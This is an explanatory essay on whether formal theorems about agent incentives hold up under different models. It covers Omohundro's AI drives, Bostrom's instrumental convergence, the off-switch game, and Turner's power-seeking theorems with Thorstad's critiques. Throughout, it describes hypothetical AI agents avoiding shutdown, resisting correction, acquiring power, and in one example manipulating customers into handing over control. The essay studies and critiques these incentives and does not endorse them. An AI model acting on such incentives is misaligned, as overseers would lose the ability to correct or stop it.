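# Which agent incentive results survive partial observability, embeddedness and self-modification

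## What is an incentive result, and what does the choice of model fix in advance?

An incentive result is a theorem about which actions are best for an agent of a given kind, or best for most of the goals it might have. An agent here is anything that has a goal and picks actions to serve it, such as a robot, a program or a player in a game. These theorems matter in AI safety because many of them show that agents with very different goals gain by keeping options open, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. But each theorem is proved within a particular mathematical model, which fixes in advance what the agent sees, what its goals range over, who else acts, and whether anything can change the agent. Together these assumptions form the modelling frame.

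### The informal claim

The argument came before most of the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) works through his favourite example, a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot wins no more games if someone unplugs it, so by its own measure it does better if it prevents that. It also gains from extra computing power, which would help its search for moves, and from money, which would buy chess books and tutors. The same intermediate steps would be useful for almost any other long-running goal.

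In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a thesis, which he named instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain goals, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, because these raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He disliked the word "drive" because people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any drive to do it.

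Bostrom also added qualifications that later readers often omit. Acquiring resources may take more effort than it is worth to an agent without the technology to use them. An agent that arrives late among powerful competitors may find nothing left to take. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect one particular copy. Nearly all of these qualifications concern the modelling frame, since they depend on who else is present and on what the agent is made of.

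Keeping options open is the more abstract idea behind the other two conclusions, and much of the later formal work starts from it. A robot that is off has no further choices, and a robot with money and computing power has more choices than one without them.

### One robot, four models

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a short version of the shutdown argument: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. So take a robot that carries coffee in an office. Each minute it works, it delivers a cup and earns a reward of 1. There is an off-switch on the wall, and in any given minute there is a 10 per cent chance that someone presses it, after which the robot stays off for good and earns nothing. The robot can instead spend one minute cutting the wire. It delivers no coffee in that minute, and from then on the switch does nothing. (Assume that nobody presses the switch while it cuts.)

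A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent sees the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives chess and Go as clear examples, where the state is the board position and each move leads to exactly one next position.

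A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where a reward $t$ minutes away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. An optimal policy has the highest value available. Utility is more general than reward. A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, and that number need not be a sum of rewards from each minute.

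With $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving the switch alone is worth $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.9)$, or about 5.3, and cutting the wire is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the optimal policy is to cut. With $\gamma = 0.5$, leaving it alone is worth about 1.8 and cutting is worth 1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The optimal policy changes at a discount factor of roughly 0.76. It depends just as much on the reward function. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.9 but the robot receives a reward of 2 for every minute it spends off, leaving the switch alone is worth about 14.7, compared with 9 for cutting. Even in this toy model, the robot avoids shutdown only for some combinations of discount factor, reward lost by cutting the wire, and reward function.

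Now suppose an electrician may already have disconnected the switch, and the robot can see only an indicator lamp that is right 80 per cent of the time. The model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The state still changes as in an MDP, but the agent's observations may leave it uncertain what the state is. The agent can act on its belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has done and observed. If the robot must decide once, before seeing the lamp, and the switch is equally likely to be live or dead, cutting is still worth 9 and leaving the switch alone is worth about 7.6, so it cuts. If the lamp first indicates a dead switch, the probability of a live one falls to 0.2 and leaving it alone is worth about 9.05, so the robot leaves it alone and continues with the coffee.

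Partial observability does not require new mathematics. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a standard way to turn any POMDP into an MDP whose states are belief states. The resulting state space is much larger, and usually infinite.

We can also model the person at the switch as a decision-maker. So far she has been a fixed 10 per cent chance per minute, whatever the robot does, but a real person who sees the robot cutting the wire may pull the plug at the wall. The model then becomes a game, which is a model with two or more agents, each with its own actions and payoffs. Each one's best policy depends on the other's, so the usual solution is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

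*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also changes the robot's goal. The robot's payoff is now the human's own utility, which the robot does not know exactly. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide, which is called deference. For example, rearranging the kitchen might be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once then has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If she knows which case holds and stops the robot only in the bad one, waiting has an expected value of 6. If a coin toss decides instead, waiting has an expected value of 1.

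Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that when the press is a chance event unrelated to the value of the action, waiting never beats the better of acting and switching off. So one modelling choice, whether her decision depends on what is good for her, determines whether the robot has any positive reason to leave her in control of the switch.

In all three models, the robot's decision procedure is not part of the modelled environment. "Off" is a state like any other, in which the robot still receives its 0 (or 2) every minute. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent dualistic if it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Their illustration is Alexei, who plays a video game with a screen and a controller and never has to think about his own brain. Their formal example is AIXI, an idealised agent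 that plans over every computable environment.

Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she acts on. An embedded agent like her has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. If the coffee robot is embedded, the program that chooses its actions runs on a computer in the same office. Someone can copy that program, and a spilled cup or the robot's own edits can damage it. If a second copy is running on another machine, it is no longer obvious what the off-switch turns off.

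Planning becomes harder to define for an embedded agent. The usual method is to list the actions, predict what each would lead to, and take the best. An agent that is part of the world it is predicting may be able to predict its own choice, and then it has trouble working out what the other actions would have led to. Demski and Garrabrant describe their paper as an informal survey of obstacles. The embedded-agent "model" is a family of partial models, each of which addresses some of the four features and leaves the rest unaddressed.

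### Best for one goal, best for most, and likely in practice

The calculation for the coffee robot showed that cutting the wire is best for one stated goal. The deference theorem is limited in the same way, since it covers a robot whose goal is the human's utility. Such results can be exact and still imply nothing about a robot with some other goal.

A stronger kind of claim covers most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when that action is optimal for most reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines it by drawing a utility function at random under three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, no region of possible utility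 functions has probability zero, and total indifference has probability zero. An option is weakly convergent if an agent with this random utility function is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

The result for survival depends heavily on a small assumption, that a surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about the one future a destroyed agent has. If it could, survival offers every prospect that destruction offers and usually more, and Tarsney proves that a strictly larger set of prospects is strictly convergent. He grants that the assumption takes some idealisation.

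Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws desires at random but reaches a weaker conclusion. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival or resources as such. Part of the difference seems to come from that same condition, because Gallow's desires range over complete ways the world could be, and a world with an idle robot can differ in value from one with a wrecked robot. Both results include a bias towards keeping options open, but they differ on whether staying alive always means having more options.

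The third kind of claim is about what a real system will probably do, which a theorem about optimal policies can't establish on its own. Turner and colleagues leave the step from optimal to learned policies to future work. Gallow points out that "the agent will be incentivised to get X" can mean either that X would be valuable to have or that it is rational to pursue X. Being a billionaire would help him with his projects, but he isn't going to try to become one because he values the time more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that Bostrom shifts between these two meanings in a single sentence, which begins with what would help achieve a goal and ends with what agents will pursue.

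Thorstad also objects to using claims about "most goals" as forecasts. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was ever at much risk of becoming one. The objection seems right. It doesn't refute the theorems, but predicting an agent's behavior from them requires a further premise about which goals training produces.

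### What it takes to survive a change of model

We can find out which assumption a conclusion depends on by changing the model and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it can be restated in the new model and still follows, it survives. If it follows only with an added assumption, it survives conditionally. For example, shutdown avoidance survives conditionally in the off-switch game. The robot does better by waiting when it is unsure what the human wants and she chooses well, but it again has a reason to bypass her if it is certain of her wishes and expects her to make mistakes. A conclusion is an artifact if an equally good description of the same situation reverses it or makes it disappear.

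"Equally good" needs a definition, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) offers a usable one. Two models qualify if they are the same object under different names, or if a theorem supplies a map between them that preserves the value of every strategy and therefore the solutions. Otherwise the likeness is only an analogy. For instance, treating other agents as part of the environment is exact while their behaviour stays fixed, but fails once they start to learn. In the off-switch game, the environment must also contain, as a hidden variable, whatever the human's choice depends on. Deference remains the best policy if that variable is included, but without it her choice is again modelled as a coin toss.

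A POMDP and its belief-state version have the same best policy for any given reward function, but converting one to the other can still mislead when a claim is about most goals. The expected reward of a belief state is the probability-weighted average of the rewards of the hidden states it covers. Someone who assigns rewards to belief states freely, as though they were separate outcomes, also counts goals that do not exist in the original problem.

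Thorstad gives the clearest example of a result that may be an artifact of the model. In an environment that Turner and colleagues use as an illustration, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, and their theorem favours the rooms because each offers more futures. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of connected states called Dreamland. The agent can wander there forever, doing harmless things like counting sheep, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours entering it.

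Whether this undermines the original conclusion depends on whether Dreamland is the same situation as shutdown. If goals could depend on which sheep the agent counts, Dreamland contains more distinct possibilities than an off state, and the theorem is right to distinguish the two. If they could not, the extra states add nothing relevant. Thorstad then argues that a method whose results can be changed by adding such states was never a good guide to how agents treat shutdown. A defender can reply that states which no goal distinguishes should count as one, both in Dreamland and in the rooms. That reply is fair, but it requires an account of which differences goals can depend on, and the MDP does not contain one.

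## What has been proved for an agent that sees the whole state?

Much of the theory for an agent that sees the full state comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Turner and colleagues take an MDP without a reward function and ask which actions are optimal as the reward function varies. They prove that the layout of the states alone can make one action optimal for more reward functions than another.

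Their running example is the environment in which Thorstad swapped shutdown for Dreamland. From the start, the agent can enter a left-hand room, a right-hand room or a dead end that represents shutdown, and it can't return from any of them. Each room has an entrance, where the agent can't stay, and two inner states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either inner state forever or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one inner state, because the other sends it straight back.

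### Options as patterns of visits

Turner and colleagues describe an option by how much time the agent spends in each state. If it follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$, its visit distribution is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}]$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. The result is a list of discounted visit counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in the dead end has a count of 10 for that state and 0 for everything else. To find the value of a policy, multiply each state's count by its reward and add up the products. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore contains everything about the agent's options that can affect its value.

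An option is non-dominated if, for some reward function and discount factor, it is strictly better than every alternative. Moving back and forth in the left-hand room is non-dominated because it is the only way to keep visiting the state where the agent can't stay. Moving back and forth between the two inner states of the right-hand room is never the only best policy, because staying in the better one is at least as good.

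The optimality probability of an action is the probability that some optimal policy takes it, when we draw the reward function at random from a chosen distribution.

### POWER

An optimal policy's value depends on the goal. To measure how well placed an agent is for goals in general, Turner and colleagues average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

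Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of an optimal policy from $s$. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot control that reward. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent receives the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. From an inner state of the right-hand room, the agent can spend every later step in whichever inner state has the higher reward. The expected maximum of two uniform draws is 2/3, so the POWER there is 2/3. Both values hold at every discount factor $\gamma$. The left-hand state where the agent can stay has POWER $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$. This falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as $\gamma$ rises, because the agent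 can visit the other inner state only every second step.

POWER depends on the reward distribution as well as the state. If all the reward is in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. A move towards more POWER also need not be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which one move leads to POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The higher-POWER state there is a detour for most reward functions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language account of the theory, compares this to money, which people mostly earn in order to spend.

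### Why the larger set of options wins the count

The central proof uses the permuted variants of a reward function, which are all the reward functions we can get by reassigning its values among the states. The set of these variants is the reward function's orbit.

Suppose an agent must choose between actions $a$ and $b$, and $a$'s options contain a relabelled copy of $b$'s. This means we can swap some states in pairs so that every visit distribution available after $b$ becomes one available after $a$, with the same discounted counts. Now take any reward function $R$ for which $b$ is strictly better, and let $R'$ be $R$ with the rewards of the paired states swapped.

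Under $R'$, action $a$ is worth at least as much as $b$ was under $R$, because the copies of $b$'s options now collect the rewards that the originals used to collect. Action $b$, in turn, is worth at most as much as $a$ was under $R$, because $b$'s options now collect what their copies used to collect, and those copies were already among $a$'s options. Writing $V_a$ and $V_b$ for the best value available after each action,

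$$V_a(R') \;\geq\; V_b(R) \;>\; V_a(R) \;\geq\; V_b(R')$$

so $a$ is strictly better under $R'$. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so every variant that favours $b$ has its own partner that favours $a$. It follows that $a$ is at least as good as $b$ in at least half of the permuted variants of any reward function. If $a$ also has a non-dominated option with no counterpart after $b$, the same claim with $a$ and $b$ exchanged is false.

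In the running example, the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room, so the count for going right is at least as high as the count for going left at every discount factor. By a similar argument, states with more options in this sense have at least as much POWER under most permuted distributions.

The theorem also requires that no third action leads to the states involved, because comparing the original two actions would then no longer determine what is optimal. In the travel example from Turner's plain-language account, someone who has to reach a random point on Earth quickly will usually start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if they own a jet that can take off from where they are.

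### Shutdown under average reward

The dead end needs separate treatment because neither room contains an exact copy of its single option. An agent that enters the dead end is there from the first step, while an agent that enters a room spends one step in the entrance, so their discounted visit counts don't match.

Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by judging policies on long-run average reward, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. Only the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state then matters, so the step in the entrance has no effect. Their corollary concerns any state where the agent could stay forever. If at least one other such state exists, ending up somewhere else is optimal for at least as many permuted variants as ending up there. If two others exist, the reverse claim fails. The proof again swaps rewards. Whenever a reward function makes one of these states the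 best place to end up, exchanging its reward with another's makes the other at least as good.

If shutdown is a state with no exit, an agent that enters it cannot end up anywhere else, so under average reward, most variants of the reward function favour avoiding it.

The coffee robot from the previous section shows how much this depends on the alternatives. If it leaves the switch alone, someone eventually presses it and the robot stays off for good. If it cuts the wire, it carries coffee for ever. For every reward function that favours being off, there is one that favours carrying coffee, so equal numbers favour each choice. If the robot could also sort mail for ever after cutting the wire, cutting would lead to two possible lasting outcomes and leaving the switch alone to only one. Given three different rewards, twice as many ways of assigning them to the outcomes would then favour cutting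 the wire as would favour leaving the switch alone.

Nothing in the proof is specific to shutdown. The same corollary implies that a robot maximising average reward will tend not to stay for ever in one particular spot in the middle of a room. It may still pass through that spot, but it can't leave the off state once it enters.

Turner's plain account also applies the idea to noughts and crosses against an opponent with a fixed strategy, where each final board lasts for ever. In one position, a single move keeps the game going and leaves five final boards reachable, while every other move ends the game at once. With random rewards and a very patient agent, continuing is optimal 50 per cent of the time and each other move 10 per cent of the time. Continuing is therefore no more likely to be optimal than all the other moves combined.

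### How discounting and chance break the result

With a discount factor below 1, the shutdown conclusion can reverse. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* has a small game that shows how. The agent can take candy at once and have candy for ever, or it can wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug, which also last for ever. Waiting is better when

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{wait}} + \gamma \max(r_{\text{chocolate}}, r_{\text{hug}}) \;>\; r_{\text{candy}}$$

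With uniform rewards and discount factor $\gamma$, the probability that waiting is the better choice is $1/2 + \gamma/6$. This is 1/2 when the agent ignores the future ($\gamma = 0$) and approaches 2/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so waiting is more likely than not to be better at every discount factor in between.

That advantage depends on the uniform rewards. The game has five states, counting the start, so there are 120 ways to assign them the rewards 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15. With $\gamma$ close to 1, waiting is best in 80 of these and candy in 40. With $\gamma = 0.5$, candy is best in 70 and waiting in 50. The agent that waits receives a mixture of two rewards, which rarely beats a single good reward when most rewards are near the maximum and a few are far below it. Turner gives a more extreme example, with a different layout and rewards skewed in the same direction, in which a move that leaves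 no further choices is optimal for about 91 per cent of reward functions at one discount factor.

Choosing between candy and waiting has the same structure as choosing between the dead end and the right-hand room. Thorstad presents the shutdown result in the running example as holding at every discount factor, but the theorem he relies on doesn't cover that comparison. He therefore credits the theory with a stronger result than has been proved here, and correcting this mistake strengthens his critique.

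Chance can also break the copying condition. Suppose a robot can shut down or stay on and aim for one of two permanent jobs. If it always gets the job it aims for, then for any three different rewards, staying on is best in four of the six ways to assign them to the three outcomes. But suppose it ends up in the wrong job 10 per cent of the time. Shutting down still leads to a single state with certainty, while aiming for a job doesn't, so no relabelling of the states makes the two options match. With rewards of 0, 95 and 100, shutting down is now best in four of the six assignments. For example, when being off is worth 95, aiming for the better job is worth only 90 on average.

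Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave the case of "almost similar" options for future work. A small amount of noise may matter little for many reward functions, but the guarantee no longer holds for every reward function.

Their other assumptions are easier to state. The MDP is finite, and reward depends on the current state, so goals about whole histories need a different count. The agent also follows an optimal policy, which is a strong idealisation. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, as Turner and colleagues point out, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. (Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument to agents that are not optimal.)

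### What "most" counts

"Most" in these theorems refers to a count within one orbit that weights every permuted variant equally. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that, in practice, people may be more likely to specify some variants than others. The counts also compare only two things at a time. The variants that give the dead end less POWER than a state in the left-hand room need not be the same ones that give that left-hand state less POWER than a state in the right-hand room.

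Thorstad uses an agent in the running example to show how a count of value assignments differs from a forecast of behaviour. The agent values the dead end at 3, the inner states of the left-hand room at 2 each, those of the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If we reassign its eight values at random and judge by average reward, shutdown is strictly best only about 19 per cent of the time. But that percentage doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because it acts on the values it actually has.

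Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier and longer version of the critique, distinguishes two readings of the count. First, it could describe how a given agent will behave. But if the agent is unsure about its reward, the distribution it uses to choose already includes that uncertainty, and further permutations add nothing. Second, it could mean that slightly different designers or training would have given the agent one of the other variants. That would be a reason for concern, but the MDP does not model designers or training.

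Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They write that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify a variant without bad incentives. That may well be true, but the theorems don't show how hard it is.

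### From the theorems to catastrophe

Arguments that AI could permanently disempower humanity need a much stronger premise than a tendency to keep options open. The premise, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He compares earning a monthly salary, robbing a bank and seeking control of the world. All three are ways to get power, but evidence that people want a salary is not evidence that they want to control the world.

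Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems support a different premise. Shutdown avoidance matters most once an agent already has a harmful goal, because it answers the suggestion that we could just turn the agent off. It doesn't show that the agent would have such a goal. Turner and colleagues do go further, but only by conjecturing that optimal policies accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Thorstad replies that keeping options open need not mean taking everything, and cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

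The word "power" also makes the step seem smaller than it is. POWER measures how well an agent could do across a range of goals, and has no term for what happens to anyone else. More of it is useful for saving whales as well as for harming people. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers other agents.

Thorstad also uses Dreamland to question whether the threat would last. If the count predicts behaviour, designers could easily remove the threat by building a Dreamland, which most agents would enter and never leave. It is hard to believe this would work, since an agent that strongly preferred something outside would go there. But by the same reasoning, an agent that strongly preferred being off would switch itself off, however many other states there were.

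Turner's view of what the theorems imply has changed a great deal. The 2021 version of the joint paper stated that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went much further, writing that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" and predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023 he added a note to his plain account of the theory, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, where they are part of the training process and need not become the trained agent's goal.

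John Wentworth pointed out another limitation in a review published below Turner's account. Each state in such an MDP is a single block with no parts, which makes it hard to define a resource, to say which part of the world an agent controls, or to describe two agents competing for the same thing. Turner agreed. The theory therefore gives little direct support to the claim about acquiring resources, which is central to Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, but a great deal to the claim about keeping options open.

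The 2023 note seems too harsh on the theorems as mathematics, and about right on their use as forecasts. The permutation argument assumes no human instincts, so it answers some critics who had suggested that worries about power-seeking come from attributing such instincts to machines. If one action leads to a larger set of options in the required sense, then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favor that action as favor the alternative. The shutdown result is more fragile because it requires a very patient agent, several lasting alternatives to being off, and, most importantly, a reason to count shutdown as one outcome and everything else as many.

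## Does the result depend on how goals and histories are described?

The permutation argument in the previous section counted ways to assign rewards to states, but it also applies to other kinds of outcome. Turner later noted that the proof covers any agent that compares finite sets of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), gives each outcome a number and picks the lottery with the highest expected value. One set must still contain a relabelled copy of the other. An outcome can be a state, a whole sequence of observations, or a sequence that also includes the agent's own actions. The theorem therefore doesn't need an MDP, but its conclusion depends on what counts as an outcome.

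### One environment, three kinds of goal

In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps. At each step it chooses one pixel to flip between black and white. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what the camera shows. After any other first action, it keeps control until the end. In a two-by-two image, the agent has four actions, and we can compare flipping pixel 1 first with flipping pixel 2 first.

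Suppose the agent's goal is a utility function over observation histories, which assigns a value to each complete sequence of images. If the agent flips pixel 1, it dies and only one sequence is possible. If it flips pixel 2, it has four choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, and each choice produces a different image, so $4^{49}$ sequences are possible, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. If all the utilities are different, dying is better than flipping pixel 2 only if the single dead sequence has a higher value than all the others. This is true for one in every $4^{49}+1$ ways of assigning the values. With a 100-by-100-pixel image, there are $10^{196}$ sequences in which the agent survives.

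Now suppose the goal is a reward function over states, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. To make the environment an MDP, Turner adds a clock and an alive-or-dead marker to each state, and lets the agent stay for ever in the state it reaches at the end, so only that final state affects the average. A dead agent can reach one final state. Turner counts 16 for a living agent, one for each possible image, and concludes that at least 16/17 of the permuted variants favour staying alive or are indifferent. That count is too high, because every step flips exactly one pixel, so the starting image and the number of steps determine whether the final number of black pixels is odd or even. A living agent can therefore finish on only 8 of the 16 images, and the correct fraction is 8/9. This doesn't affect his larger point that an enormous number of histories end in the same image and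 all score the same under a goal about final states.

Finally, the goal can range over action-observation histories, which record what the agent did as well as what it saw. A dead agent still picks a pixel at every step, although its choices don't change the image. The goal can therefore give the same frozen image different values depending on whether the agent chose pixels 3, 1 and 4 or chose pixel 2 three times. There are $4^{49}$ histories that begin with pixel 1 and $4^{49}$ that begin with pixel 2. Pairing each history in the first group with one in the second and swapping their values turns every utility function that favours one first action into one that favours the other.

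| What the goal ranges over | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Variants for which pixel 2 is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | $4^{49}$ | at least $4^{49}/(4^{49}+1)$ |
| States, with average reward | 1 | 8 | at least 8/9 |
| Action-observation histories | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | at least 1/2, with equal numbers strictly favouring each |

Adding detail to the description doesn't by itself remove the effect. If a better camera split every possible sequence into two, there would be two dead sequences and twice as many live ones, so the ratio would stay the same. A record of actions, however, splits only the dead branch. While the agent is alive, the images already show which pixels it flipped, so the record adds nothing. After it dies, the record turns one future into $4^{49}$. The decision tree then has four branches at every step on both sides,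 so the two sides are the same size. Turner says that the best policy for a typical goal of this kind would look like random twitching.

### How the count grows with the options

The figures for observation histories and for states are both instances of a scaling rule. Turner first set out the rule informally in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, and later added the same warning about reward functions that he gave his earlier account. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version, which says that if a larger set of options contains $n$ separate copies of a smaller set, the larger set is at least as good as the smaller one for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the permuted variants of any goal.

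The proof extends the swap from the previous section. If a variant strictly favours the smaller set, swapping values with the first copy gives a variant that strictly favours the larger one. Swapping with the second copy gives another, and so on up to the $n$th. These $n$ variants are all different, since the best outcome lies in a different copy each time. Two different starting variants can't lead to the same result either, because undoing the swap recovers the variant we started from. If $N_{\text{small}}$ and $N_{\text{large}}$ are the numbers of variants that strictly favour each set, then

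$$N_{\text{large}} \geq n\,N_{\text{small}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{N_{\text{small}}}{N_{\text{small}}+N_{\text{large}}} \leq \frac{1}{n+1}$$

and any ties only make the share on the left smaller.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, where the player can move towards a ghost and die, or move away and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Surviving is best in four of the six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes, as with the robot's two permanent jobs in the previous section. This is exactly the 2/3 that the rule guarantees for $n = 2$.

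The rule also applies when the agent loses some control but survives. Suppose the first action in the two-by-two pixel environment left the agent able to flip only two of the four pixels. It would then have $2^{49}$ observation histories available instead of $4^{49}$. The larger set contains $2^{49}$ separate copies of the smaller one, so keeping full control is at least as good for all but about one variant in $6 \times 10^{14}$.

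Turner inferred that AIXI with a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than an optimal reinforcement learner with a random reward function. The arithmetic supports this, but such a utility function is a list of more than $10^{29}$ unrelated numbers, and nobody would write or train a goal like that. The near-certainty comes from letting goals distinguish between so many sequences, when any plausible goal would treat most of them alike.

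### The unrolling objection

In a public exchange with Turner, a critic pointed out that anyone can add a log of the agent's past actions to each state of any MDP without changing anything else. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, so the MDP "unrolls" into a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If the rewards of the states in this tree are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same POWER. The critic thought it absurd that adding a harmless log could remove the case for instrumental convergence.

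Suppose the office computer logs every command issued by the coffee robot from the first section, including commands it issues while its motors are off. If the robot's goal is still to deliver coffee, cutting the wire and leaving the switch alone are each worth exactly what they were before, so its best policy is the same. This is also true for every other goal that doesn't depend on the log. The log changes only the count over all possible goals, which now includes goals that depend on which commands the robot issued after someone switched it off.

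Turner accepted that most goals over the unrolled states favour no particular action. He replied that the original goals, carried over to the new model, are a small and highly structured group whose rewards depend on the world and not on the log, and that they favour avoiding shutdown as often as before. In his view, a theory of incentives should give different answers for different models, because the way an agent represents states and actions determines which goals it can have, and the environment determines what those actions can change.

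He also argued that the log is strange because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent. With an ordinary security camera, a dead agent can't affect the footage, so only one recording is possible after death, while many are possible if the agent survives. The usual argument for survival then applies again.

The critic answered with the example of a robot locked in a box. It can still move its arms, and each movement leaves a trace, but nothing it does affects anything outside. If the box is a tiny part of the world, the robot is for most purposes no different from a dead one, yet it has as many possible futures as a free one. Thorstad's Dreamland has the same structure. The critic added that deterministic, time-reversible physics would make a separate log unnecessary, since everything that happened earlier could be worked out from the exact state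 of the world (unless two actions had identical effects). Turner himself has noted that an agent which sees the full state of a reversible world is in much the same position as one whose goal covers its own actions. He added that reversibility alone doesn't remove the effect if the agent sees only part of the state.

They also disagreed about a sales chatbot whose text keeps appearing in the world whatever anyone does. The critic imagined that the chatbot was rewarded for the customer's total payments, and that its best policy was to write text that manipulated people into handing over control of their computers. Turner replied that this was one goal, and that nothing in the model made most goals favour such manipulation. The chatbot had no control to gain or lose, because the model assumed that nobody could stop the text. Both points seem right, since a goal about payments could make seizing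 control worthwhile even in a model where goals in general show no tendency towards it.

By the test in the first section, the logged and unlogged models are equally good descriptions for any goal that ignores the log, because every policy has the same value in both. An agent with such a goal should therefore act the same way in either model. The claim about most goals survives the change of model only if we also assume that goals rarely depend on actions that have no effect on anything else. This assumption doesn't follow from the theorem, but it is plausible for goals that people would want a machine to have. For example, nobody would design a coffee robot whose goal depends on which disconnected buttons it presses.

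The exchange didn't settle how to justify that premise. The critic proposed weighting each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI that has it, which would presumably favour goals with short descriptions. Few goals that depend arbitrarily on the log have short descriptions. Turner countered that many simple goals do depend on the log, such as a reward of 1 if the log begins with a particular sequence of actions and 0 otherwise.

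Another participant in the discussion tried to prove that weighting by simplicity would make little difference. Suppose a goal that takes $K$ bits to describe has weight $2^{-K}$. The scaling rule pairs each goal that favours dying with $N$ goals that favour surviving, and a program can describe any of these by describing the original goal and then a swap. But it needs about $\log_2 N$ extra bits to say which swap, plus some number $c$ of bits to describe the environment and find the swaps that work. The combined weight of the $N$ partners is then

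$$N \times 2^{-(K + \log_2 N + c)} = 2^{-c} \times 2^{-K}$$

The advantage in numbers cancels out, so the argument guarantees only that the partners together have at least $2^{-c}$ of the original goal's weight, and $c$ could easily exceed 100. The participant withdrew the claim. Simple goals may still favour survival, but this argument doesn't prove it.

### Random desires without an MDP

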